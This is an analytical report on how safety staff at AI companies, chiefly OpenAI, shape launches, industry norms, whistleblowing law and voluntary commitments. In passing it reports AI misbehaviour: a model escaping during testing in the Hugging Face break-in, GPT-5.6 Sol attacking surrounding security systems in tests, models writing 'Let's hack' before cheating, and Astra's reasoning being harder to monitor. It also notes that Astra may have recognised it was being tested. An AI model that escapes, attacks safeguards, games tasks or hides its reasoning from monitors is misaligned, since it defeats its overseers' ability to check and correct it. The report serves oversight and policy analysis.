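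It is harder to say how much the safety team contributed to this. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, and the reported break-up of the Preparedness team came only a week or so before it. The company was also under outside pressure. On 25 July, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that OpenAI had to explain how the Critical threshold worked if the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet it. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), though it admitted that the incident had shown how urgent they were. Such pressure makes it easier for testers to call a model Critical, because outsiders are already asking why the previous one wasn't.

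The process also left one of the safety staff's concerns unresolved. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works, and Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessors'. Korbak had been investigating why. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had released a model that it knew was better at evading monitoring. OpenAI could point to tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. These results are reassuring unless Astra recognised that it was being tested, which is difficult to check when its reasoning is hard to monitor.

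In July 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw it fail in ways that the usual tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

The other case comes from Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams. OpenAI's first draft of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, did not say whether the company would release a model it knew to be Critical. One senior executive asked staff, in effect, whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release High or Critical models unless the company could reduce the risk. OpenAI made that promise, and Saunders gave it some credit. But the chief executive could still overrule the advisory group, and many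 or all of the people who had spoken up later left. Astra, a Critical model with safeguards, went on sale under much the same exception for reduced risk.

A safety team that can stop a launch but not an experiment has no authority over dangers that arise during testing, as the Hugging Face break-in did. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models labeled Critical, and as of July OpenAI had not given any model that label. It was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

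### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Academics studied employees in a similar position before frontier safety teams were well known. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), by Bogdana Rakova and colleagues, draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on making AI systems fair and accountable. The organisations usually acted only when regulators or the press pushed them. Nobody was clearly responsible for the work, so often no team took it on, and what companies rewarded didn't match what they said they valued.

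For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 AI ethics workers and found three main obstacles: product launches took priority, ethics was hard to express in the metrics companies used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations destroyed the relationships staff relied on. People who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

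These are small samples of volunteers, and most of the interviewees worked on problems such as bias, not on weapons or loss of control. Frontier testers have at least one advantage over them, because a cyberattack test produces a score and a framework can specify in advance what follows from a given score, as OpenAI's did with Astra. But the finding about reorganisations fits OpenAI closely. A tester who has spent a year persuading a research manager to share early results has to start again when either of them moves.

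### Review of research before publication

A safety researcher who wants to publish usually needs the company's permission. Colleagues check the science, and then policy, communications and legal staff look for trade secrets, legal risks and anything that might embarrass the company. These reviewers can approve a paper, ask for changes, delay it or stop it. Some of this review protects the public, for example by keeping working instructions for an attack on a hospital from being published. But the same reviewers can also stop a paper because it makes the company look bad.

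In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee called the company's review of research before publication an "enormous apparatus" and said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, not accuracy. Another former researcher said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Kokotajlo also complained that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. Counting rejected papers would understate the effect of this review, because a researcher who expects a refusal may not start the project at all.

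Google has had the same problem as OpenAI. In 2020 it asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. She objected and lost her job, though Google maintained that she had resigned. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers for six months to protect its competitive position.

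Some bad news gets through companies' review of research papers. OpenAI has published research showing that its more capable models are harder to supervise, and it described the failures of its long-running model within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. But outsiders would need to know how many papers reviewers change or refuse, and on what grounds, to tell whether a company that reports few problems has few of them.

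### Do safety teams change decisions or lend their employer credibility?

Critics argue that safety teams are most useful to AI companies as a way to win trust. Transformer calls this safety-washing. A company warns that AI could be catastrophic, points to its safety research, and concludes that it should build the technology before someone worse does. This can work even if the team never changes a decision. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted in 2024 that Meta, Google and Twitter had also responded to worries about their products by hiring idealistic people to build safeguards.

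The best evidence for the critics comes from people who did safety work at AI companies. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that he criticised the company for relying on trial and error, which he wrote "guarantees periodic failures". His criticism deserves attention because his own reports had helped the company look careful. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

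Lawfare argued that the people who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over safety must have concluded that they could achieve little by staying. Someone who believes that AI could be disastrous has strong reasons to stay at OpenAI, which has models worth studying, plenty of money and talented colleagues, and where an employee is well placed to raise the alarm. The argument is good, but it is stronger evidence about OpenAI than about safety teams in general. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning, so he evidently still thought that a safety team inside an AI company could be worth joining. ABC15 reported safety departures at Anthropic as well in early 2026, though a resignation can have many causes.

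For years, the silence of former staff proved even less. Saunders describes exit agreements under which people leaving OpenAI could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. He notes that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of the Safety Advisory Group and then used such an agreement to keep that person quiet. OpenAI dropped these terms in 2024 after they became public.

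Defenders reply that the public sees the teams' failures, such as resignations, but not their successes, such as flaws fixed in training. They can also cite the three researchers OpenAI fired, whose account is hard to dismiss because they had good reason to be bitter. Korbak and colleagues wrote that until their dismissal, staff could disagree openly, and they counted the Hugging Face investigation among their proudest achievements. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had discussed joint commitments on monitoring with board members and senior executives.

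Defenders and critics of in-house safety work disagree most about what would happen if the safety staff left. Defenders expect the company to build the same model with less careful people, while critics expect it to lose some credibility, which would lead governments to step in sooner. Nobody can test these predictions directly, but the critics' prediction requires more things to happen. OpenAI lost many of its best-known safety researchers in 2024, and the United States still had no federal law on frontier AI two years later.

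The cases above support a modest version of the defence. Staff at OpenAI have changed the wording of a policy, the safeguards on a model and the date of a launch, but none of these cases shows them stopping a release that the leaders were determined to make. That much influence is enough to reduce some risks and to make the company's claims about safety more believable. Companies could help settle the argument by publishing how often the chief executive has rejected the safety staff's advice, which would reveal no technical secrets.

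### When outside pressure helps a safety team

Outside pressure can strengthen a safety team by making it more expensive to overrule. Suppose that releasing a model now instead of in six weeks is worth 10 to a company, and its testers warn of a 5% chance of a serious accident. If an accident would cost the company 100, the expected loss is 5, and a chief executive who thinks only of the company will release the model. But courts and the press will treat the company more harshly if it had a written warning on file. If the warning raises the cost of an accident to 300, the expected loss is 15, and the company does better by waiting. The testers can then change the decision without having any more formal authority than before.

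Law can have the same effect without an accident. Under SB 53, California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own published framework. That fine is small for OpenAI, but a safety manager can now tell a colleague that skipping a test may be illegal, which is usually more persuasive than saying it is unwise.

Pressure can also lead to operating rules that give staff the authority to stop work. Under the monitoring system OpenAI announced in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. The people on duty don't need to persuade the chief executive to stop, and anyone who wants to continue has to show that it is safe. The Safety Advisory Group has never had these advantages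 when reviewing a release.

The same calculation gives a company a reason to avoid having the warning in writing. Its lawyers may ask testers to report bad news by phone, to send it through the legal department so that courts can't demand it, or to describe a danger in softer words. None of the sources quoted here shows that OpenAI has done this. But the fired researchers complained about unclear rules on working with outsiders, which suggests that the company was becoming more guarded just as lawsuits and investigations were multiplying.

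Regulation can also move work from the safety team to the lawyers. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the laws of California and the European Union. Safety staff, the general counsel and the chief compliance officer may all propose changes to it, but the legal department oversees the process and decides which updates the company needs. This is a sensible way to comply with a law, but if testers find a danger that the law doesn't mention, the people in charge of the document have no legal reason to add it.

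Whether outside pressure helps a safety team depends partly on what outsiders ask for. A company's lawyers can write most of a safety framework, but the company has to involve the people who ran the tests if outsiders ask for the testers' own results, their advice and the company's reasons for rejecting any of that advice.

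## How do safety staff influence standards beyond their own company?

Safety staff who fail to persuade their own chief executive may still influence other companies. They belong to a small profession whose members read each other's papers, attend the same workshops and often move between companies. Some have also bypassed their bosses and appealed to the public.

### How safety frameworks spread

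Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. It drew on ideas from ARC Evals, a nonprofit testing group now called METR. The group's head, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. OpenAI published a framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. All three companies set thresholds in advance for when a model needs new tests or stronger precautions.

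| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Catastrophic misuse, autonomous behaviour | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomous behaviour | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, autonomous behaviour, automated AI research |
| Name for the thresholds | AI Safety Levels | Risk levels from Low to Critical | Critical Capability Levels |
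| Growth in effective compute that calls for new tests | 4 times | 2 times | 6 times |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause | No release above Medium, no further development above High | Put work on hold or take other precautions |

(Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.)

The companies in the table share a common design but use different numbers. A model whose effective compute had grown fivefold since its last tests would have been overdue for new tests at OpenAI and Anthropic but not at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind also gave itself the most discretion over what to do if a model turned out to be dangerous before the safeguards were ready.

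Safety staff designed the safety frameworks, and governments gave companies a reason to adopt them. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. A company with a deadline to publish will find it easier to adapt a rival's framework than to write one from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of that year.

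This may also explain why the format of safety frameworks spread further than their substance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Such provisions could stop a company from doing what it wants, and a safety researcher can't add them without the agreement of the people the provisions would restrain.

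### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models so that the other's tests could run. They published the results on 27 August.

OpenAI (2025) reported on four areas.

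| Area | What OpenAI wanted to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Does the model follow its developer's rules when a user tries to talk it out of them? | Claude did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Jailbreaking | Can a user trick the model into dropping its safeguards? | Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Does the model make up facts? | Claude refused as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused fewer and made up more |
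| Scheming | Does the model deceive people or pursue aims of its own? | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best |

Anthropic looked at misuse, flattery of users, sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved best, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

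These results are a poor basis for ranking the companies. In one of OpenAI's tests, OpenAI sent Claude attack messages that people had developed against particular models, and Claude might have had quite different weak spots. In one jailbreaking test, Claude looked worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automated grader. All the models were already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so the exercise couldn't have delayed a release.

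OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models did more to build trust than to establish common standards. Each company let its competitor publish unfavourable findings about its products, and each learned what the other looks for. OpenAI's staff found Anthropic's scenarios about whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior" useful because they differed from OpenAI's own. But each company used its own tests instead of the common benchmarks that OpenAI's 2019 article had recommended, and OpenAI concluded that more standardisation would make another round easier.

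The exchange also depended on goodwill, and either company could stop testing if they had a dispute. Around the start of August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI staff had broken Anthropic's terms of use, but said safety testing could continue.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum gives safety staff at rival companies a more permanent way to work together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its executive director named the same six members in testimony to Congress in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). Neither xAI nor Nvidia was among them, though both later signed the White House accord.

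To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models, has a track record on safety and intends to contribute, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). These conditions make it easier for members to trust one another, but they also exclude the companies members have most reason to worry about, those with poor safety records.

Much of the work happens in the Frontier Model Forum's specialist groups. The biology group met every two months with outside experts. In 2025 it set out what it called an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for more testing or stronger safeguards. It also proposed that companies sort test results into three tiers: those to publish, those to share only with trusted experts and those to keep private. By 2026 the Forum also had groups on cyberattacks, nuclear risks, the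 security of AI systems and safety frameworks. The Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026.

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models or their safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous new capabilities. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and the legal protections it needed. By February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, which also announced a plan to try sharing with companies outside the Forum.

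This kind of sharing is among the easiest forms of cooperation. If an attacker finds a prompt that gets Claude to plan an attack on a hospital's computers, Anthropic's staff can warn OpenAI's before the attacker tries it on ChatGPT. OpenAI becomes safer and Anthropic loses almost nothing. Reporting a dangerous capability is harder because it also reveals how far the company's research has progressed. The agreement covers attacks by AI agents that act on their own, so a member whose agents had escaped from a test could report it through the Forum, but sharing is voluntary. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* still called for clearer rules and protections for companies that share.

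The Forum is also small, with revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, a tiny fraction of what the anti-regulation fund Leading the Future started with. At least four of its six directors work in policy or public affairs, so the testers who draft its recommendations don't run it. It has done more by funding research that no company wants to fund alone. A separate $12 million fund, supported by the founding companies and several philanthropists, paid for a test of whether models can help with laboratory work on viruses. The test has 322 questions, and any company's safety team can use it.

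### Keeping models' reasoning readable

The best example of safety staff trying to create a norm concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In the standard design, a model can carry out a long series of steps only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. A second program can therefore scan this text for signs of trouble. Models about to cheat on a task have written things like "Let's hack".

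Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor models' reasoning. Of the paper's 41 authors, 22 worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. If developers reward a model only for right answers, its reasoning may become shorthand that people can't read. If they train the reasoning itself to look harmless, the model may learn to leave out signs of misbehavior. New designs might also let a model reason at length without writing anything.

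Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They did not ask for any bans, and they thought a company might reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning in return for a much better-behaved model.

Within six months, the request had become an industry recommendation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposed "industry norms" under which developers would, "all else equal", prefer designs that need written reasoning and avoid training that reasoning to "look nice". It added that other considerations could override these preferences. This qualification is scientifically sensible, but it makes the norm nearly impossible to break, because a company can always claim that other considerations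 mattered more.

Companies have adopted the part about publishing results more readily. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 with five indicators:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and details of the model's design
- how easily a person can read the reasoning
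- how well it matches what the model actually computes
- how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses
- how much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning as well as watching the model's actions

All three companies reported fully on the last indicator and partly on the other four. OpenAI was the first to include the last indicator in a routine model release, and the other two now publish it too. But each company uses its own tests, so nobody can say with confidence whose models are easiest to monitor.

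OpenAI's Astra tested the norm in September 2026. The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of the model as a "looped transformer", which passes data through the same layers several times without writing anything down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if so, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry (Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) noted that Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had both helped write the 2025 paper. Greenblatt found Astra's ability to solve hard maths problems "entirely in its head" extremely concerning.

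OpenAI's tests confirmed that Astra was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models, though the company was confident that the new design hadn't caused this. It published the finding with an independent review by Britain's AI Security Institute, and then released the model. OpenAI thus followed the norm of disclosure despite pressure, but the norm of keeping models' reasoning readable had little visible effect on the release.

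Several experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying its design and taking it further. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also reported that their newer models are harder to monitor. In the two-company game, a penalty that applied only when one company cut corners alone left both free to cut corners together. Something similar could happen here, because a company whose models become less readable at the same rate as everyone else's won't stand out.

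OpenAI said that it would not accept further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models were aligned. Some OpenAI staff want a firmer rule. Micah Carroll, who works on the risks of self-improving AI, argued that agreeing on "shared bounds" was in everyone's interest, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A published number would be more useful to Anthropic or Google than an unspecified limit, because they could adopt the same number and check whether OpenAI had kept to it.

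### What can a colleague at a rival company vouch for?

Davies and Bearman think each company may hesitate to accept the drawbacks of readable reasoning unless it is assured that its competitors will accept them too. Staff who have worked for a competitor can supply some of that assurance. Suppose company A thinks there is a 40% chance that company B properly runs its six-week cyberattack test. If the penalty for a company that cuts corners alone is 2, A will run its own test only if it is more than 50% sure that B runs its test properly. A then hires a tester from B, who says B's testing is sound. If she would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 20% when it wasn't, A's estimate should rise from 40% to 75%, which is above the 50% it needs.

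A safety tester can be useful without revealing her company's secrets. Because she has run similar tests, she can read another company's published results and judge whether they came from six weeks of work or two days. Shared methods make this easier, because she can compare results only if she knows how the other company got them. Contact between testers at different companies can also correct false alarms. Saunders's advice in *Principles for the AGI Race* is not to "race your own shadow", meaning that a company shouldn't speed up because it assumes, without checking, that the race is close.

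AI safety staff change employers often. California, where most of these companies are based, enforces almost no noncompete agreements. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, and Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic for OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, then at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at the testing organisation Apollo Research, led the 2025 paper and later joined OpenAI.

But a tester can vouch only for what she has seen. She knows how B tested its last model, but she can't promise that B's chief executive will allow six weeks for the next one. The 2025 paper has a similar caveat on its first page, which says that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of their institutions. Seniority doesn't remove this limit. Pachocki signed the paper as OpenAI's chief scientist, and fourteen months later his company released a model much harder to monitor.

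Assurance that depends on particular people is also lost when they leave. In September 2026, Korbak said publicly that he was "deeply worried" about the decline in monitorability and that OpenAI would try to reverse it. About a month later, OpenAI fired him and Balesni. An Anthropic researcher who had been reassured that the two were working on the problem would have had to find someone else to trust.

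### Letters and public criticism

Safety staff can also try to influence companies through public opinion. The best-known appeals before July 2026 differ greatly in size, and some signatories did no safety work.

| Appeal | Who took part | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, April 2018 | More than 3,000 Google employees at first, later about 4,000 | End a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage and never build technology for war | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out AI for weapons, but dropped that rule in 2025 |
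| Sam Altman's return, November 2023 | More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | Altman returned within days, and most of the directors left |
| "Right to warn", June 2024 | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous | Let staff criticise companies and report dangers without retaliation | OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy, and California passed some protections |
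| Criticism of xAI, July 2025 | Individual researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, with no joint letter | Publish the safety tests for Grok 4 | xAI published a short report in August |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees by early March | Refuse to let the Pentagon use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight | OpenAI signed a contract and then tightened it, and Google signed one in April |

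After employees protested Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, and about a dozen resigned, Google decided within two months not to renew the contract. The contract was reportedly worth $9 million at first, and Google's parent company had taken in about $111 billion the year before, so the decision cost Google little, even if it had hoped for bigger contracts later. Other companies took over the work. The protest changed what Google did for several years but didn't create an industry norm.

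**Altman's return.** The power of staff doesn't always work in favour of safety. After the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all, and the board could not run the company without them. No other appeal in the table succeeded so quickly or so completely, but this one weakened a check on management by removing most of the directors who had used their power to dismiss the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter too. Employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ruined the sale.

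**The right to warn.** The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed OpenAI's exit agreements in Vox in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign one, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. Saunders adds that the company had kept the agreements secret from current employees and refused to negotiate them. Within days, OpenAI released former staff from the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

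Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven others published their letter a couple of weeks after that change, so the letter can't have caused it. They asked every frontier AI company to accept four principles. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, would set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and would support open criticism. And they would not punish staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The least progress came on this last principle, which would require companies to give up control over some of their secrets.

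**Criticism of xAI.** When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, Boaz Barak of OpenAI called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless. Both were trying to hold xAI to a norm that their own employers usually followed, though Marks conceded that the other companies' practices had problems too. xAI published its report about six weeks after the release. New EU duties had begun to apply by then, so the criticism may have had little effect on the decision to publish. xAI could also easily dismiss the critics because they worked for its competitors.

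The Defense Department was pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use while negotiating with its rivals. The letter "We Will Not Be Divided" argued that the government could play the companies off against one another only as long as none of them knew where the others stood. This reasoning treats the dispute as an assurance game, and the letter was meant to make each company more confident that the others would also hold firm.

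It failed to keep the companies united. OpenAI announced its own contract almost at once, and the boycott by its users contributed at least as much to the contract's later amendment. In March, more than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the government in a brief to the court. These employees could speak for themselves, but their employers were trying to win contracts. In April, more than 600 Google employees asked their company to refuse classified military work, and Google agreed to do it anyway. Staff of rival companies acted together again in July, with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

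### What gives staff leverage, and what takes it away

Staff have the most leverage when they are hard to replace and threaten to leave together. OpenAI's employees met both conditions in 2023. Its safety researchers left one or a few at a time in 2024, and the company carried on. A resignation can embarrass a company once, but the person who resigns can no longer threaten to leave or see what happens inside the company.

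Inside knowledge gives even a few people influence. A tester knows how many days a company's cyberattack test took, while outsiders might only suspect that it was rushed. People also tend to believe someone who speaks against their own interest. Kokotajlo was willing to lose $1.7 million, which made it hard to accuse him of seeking attention. The right-to-warn letter was noticed around the world with only thirteen signatures, whereas a petition from thirteen members of the public would have been ignored.

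The shares that made Kokotajlo credible also discourage other employees from speaking out. AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares, so an employee whose warning delays a model may reduce the value of her own savings. Confidentiality is another obstacle. If a tester says that a model is dangerous but can't publish the evidence, the public has only her word against the company's. Some of that evidence should stay secret because it would help attackers.

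Staff also fear for their jobs, and they have reason to. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against its contract with the Israeli government. Six of the thirteen people who signed the right-to-warn letter withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

Even without these risks, employees disagree with each other. Some Google staff thought the American military should have the best technology available. About 800 Google employees signed the 2026 letter, which was less than half a percent of the company's workforce, though a larger share of its AI staff. Executives can conclude from such numbers that most employees will stay whatever the company decides. Safety researchers are divided too. Some would limit their company's models, while others would stop building them. These disagreements make it easier to unite staff behind a modest demand, such as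 publishing test results, than behind a pause.

### What does California's law protect?

Since January 2026, SB 53 has given safety staff in California a legal right to report some dangers. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for a report, or use a contract to prevent one, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53's requirements or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, to a federal authority, or to a manager or colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

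Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must send monthly updates to anyone who files a report and share reports with the company's officers and directors at least every quarter, so a tester can raise a concern even if her manager is obstructive. An employee who sues has to show only that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. If she wins, a court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

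A tester might discover that her company has skipped its cyberattack test. If the company promised the test in its published framework, it has broken the law by not following the framework, and she can safely report it. If the framework doesn't cover cyberattacks, she needs reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. She may have trouble showing this because the company skipped the test that would have measured the risk.

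The law's special protection doesn't cover contractors, who do some of the testing. Engineers and salespeople who happen to discover a danger are protected only by California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected illegality, but a dangerous model may be legal. Google DeepMind's researchers in London would have to rely mainly on British law.

SB 53 also limits its protection to staff who take their warnings to officials or their own colleagues. It does not cover going to a newspaper, publishing an open letter, or warning a rival company's safety team or an independent testing organisation such as METR. An OpenAI researcher who was fired for telling METR more than her managers wanted could not rely on the law, even though the people best placed to judge her warning are often specialists at METR or another AI company.

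## Have AI companies kept the safety promises they made together?

Most of the promises that AI companies made together before September 2026 were not backed by law, although California's law lets a tester report her company for breaking its own safety framework. The companies made their promises to the White House in July 2023, at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and under a European Union code of practice in 2025. Most of the leading companies have published the documents they promised. They have done less well on promises that cost money, and the largest companies have weakened the most demanding promise, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous.

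### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, ChatGPT was less than eight months old and the public was alarmed. In March, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, the White House called in the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and by July it was drafting an executive order on AI. The companies said they would follow their commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

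Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight other companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company could sign without changing the products it was selling.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the text. Two of the researchers independently searched documents each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that the answer was yes. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

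The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 84% among the eight companies that make such models; most of the others passed by default |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
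| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Share information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
| Test models for dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk area in the commitment, including cyberattacks |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company scored for helping citizens understand AI |
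| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 23% | Ten companies scored zero |

(The paper's abstract gives 17% for protecting weights. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets full marks in the detailed table but zero in the text.)

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could guard its weights well and still score zero. Some secrecy about security is sensible, because a full description would help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had published some evidence for each of their questions about weights.

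The scoring could also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some child abuse from being detected. The White House had asked companies to commit to "protecting children" without saying what would count, so the researchers gave credit for any constructive step.

The scores also can't show that the commitments changed anything. Companies that signed in July averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign were those whose practices already fit the commitments. If so, much of the 69% reflects what those companies were doing anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. The Forum may have helped them, but most of its members also have far more staff to write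 safety documents than a company like Stability AI.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Governments used a series of summits to pressure companies. In Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. The same day, EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act, so companies selling in Europe could expect binding duties soon.

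The Seoul promise was much stronger than the earlier one. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. But each company chose its own thresholds. Four more companies joined later, making twenty. Three are Chinese, though DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

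The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies that published early that month. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the results for all twenty:

- **Published a framework (12):** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
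- **Published something narrower (2):** IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
- **Published nothing (6):** 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

METR had listed the same twelve publishers in March 2025, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. So every company that published a framework had at least a draft out within weeks of the deadline, and the others have apparently published none in the eighteen months since.

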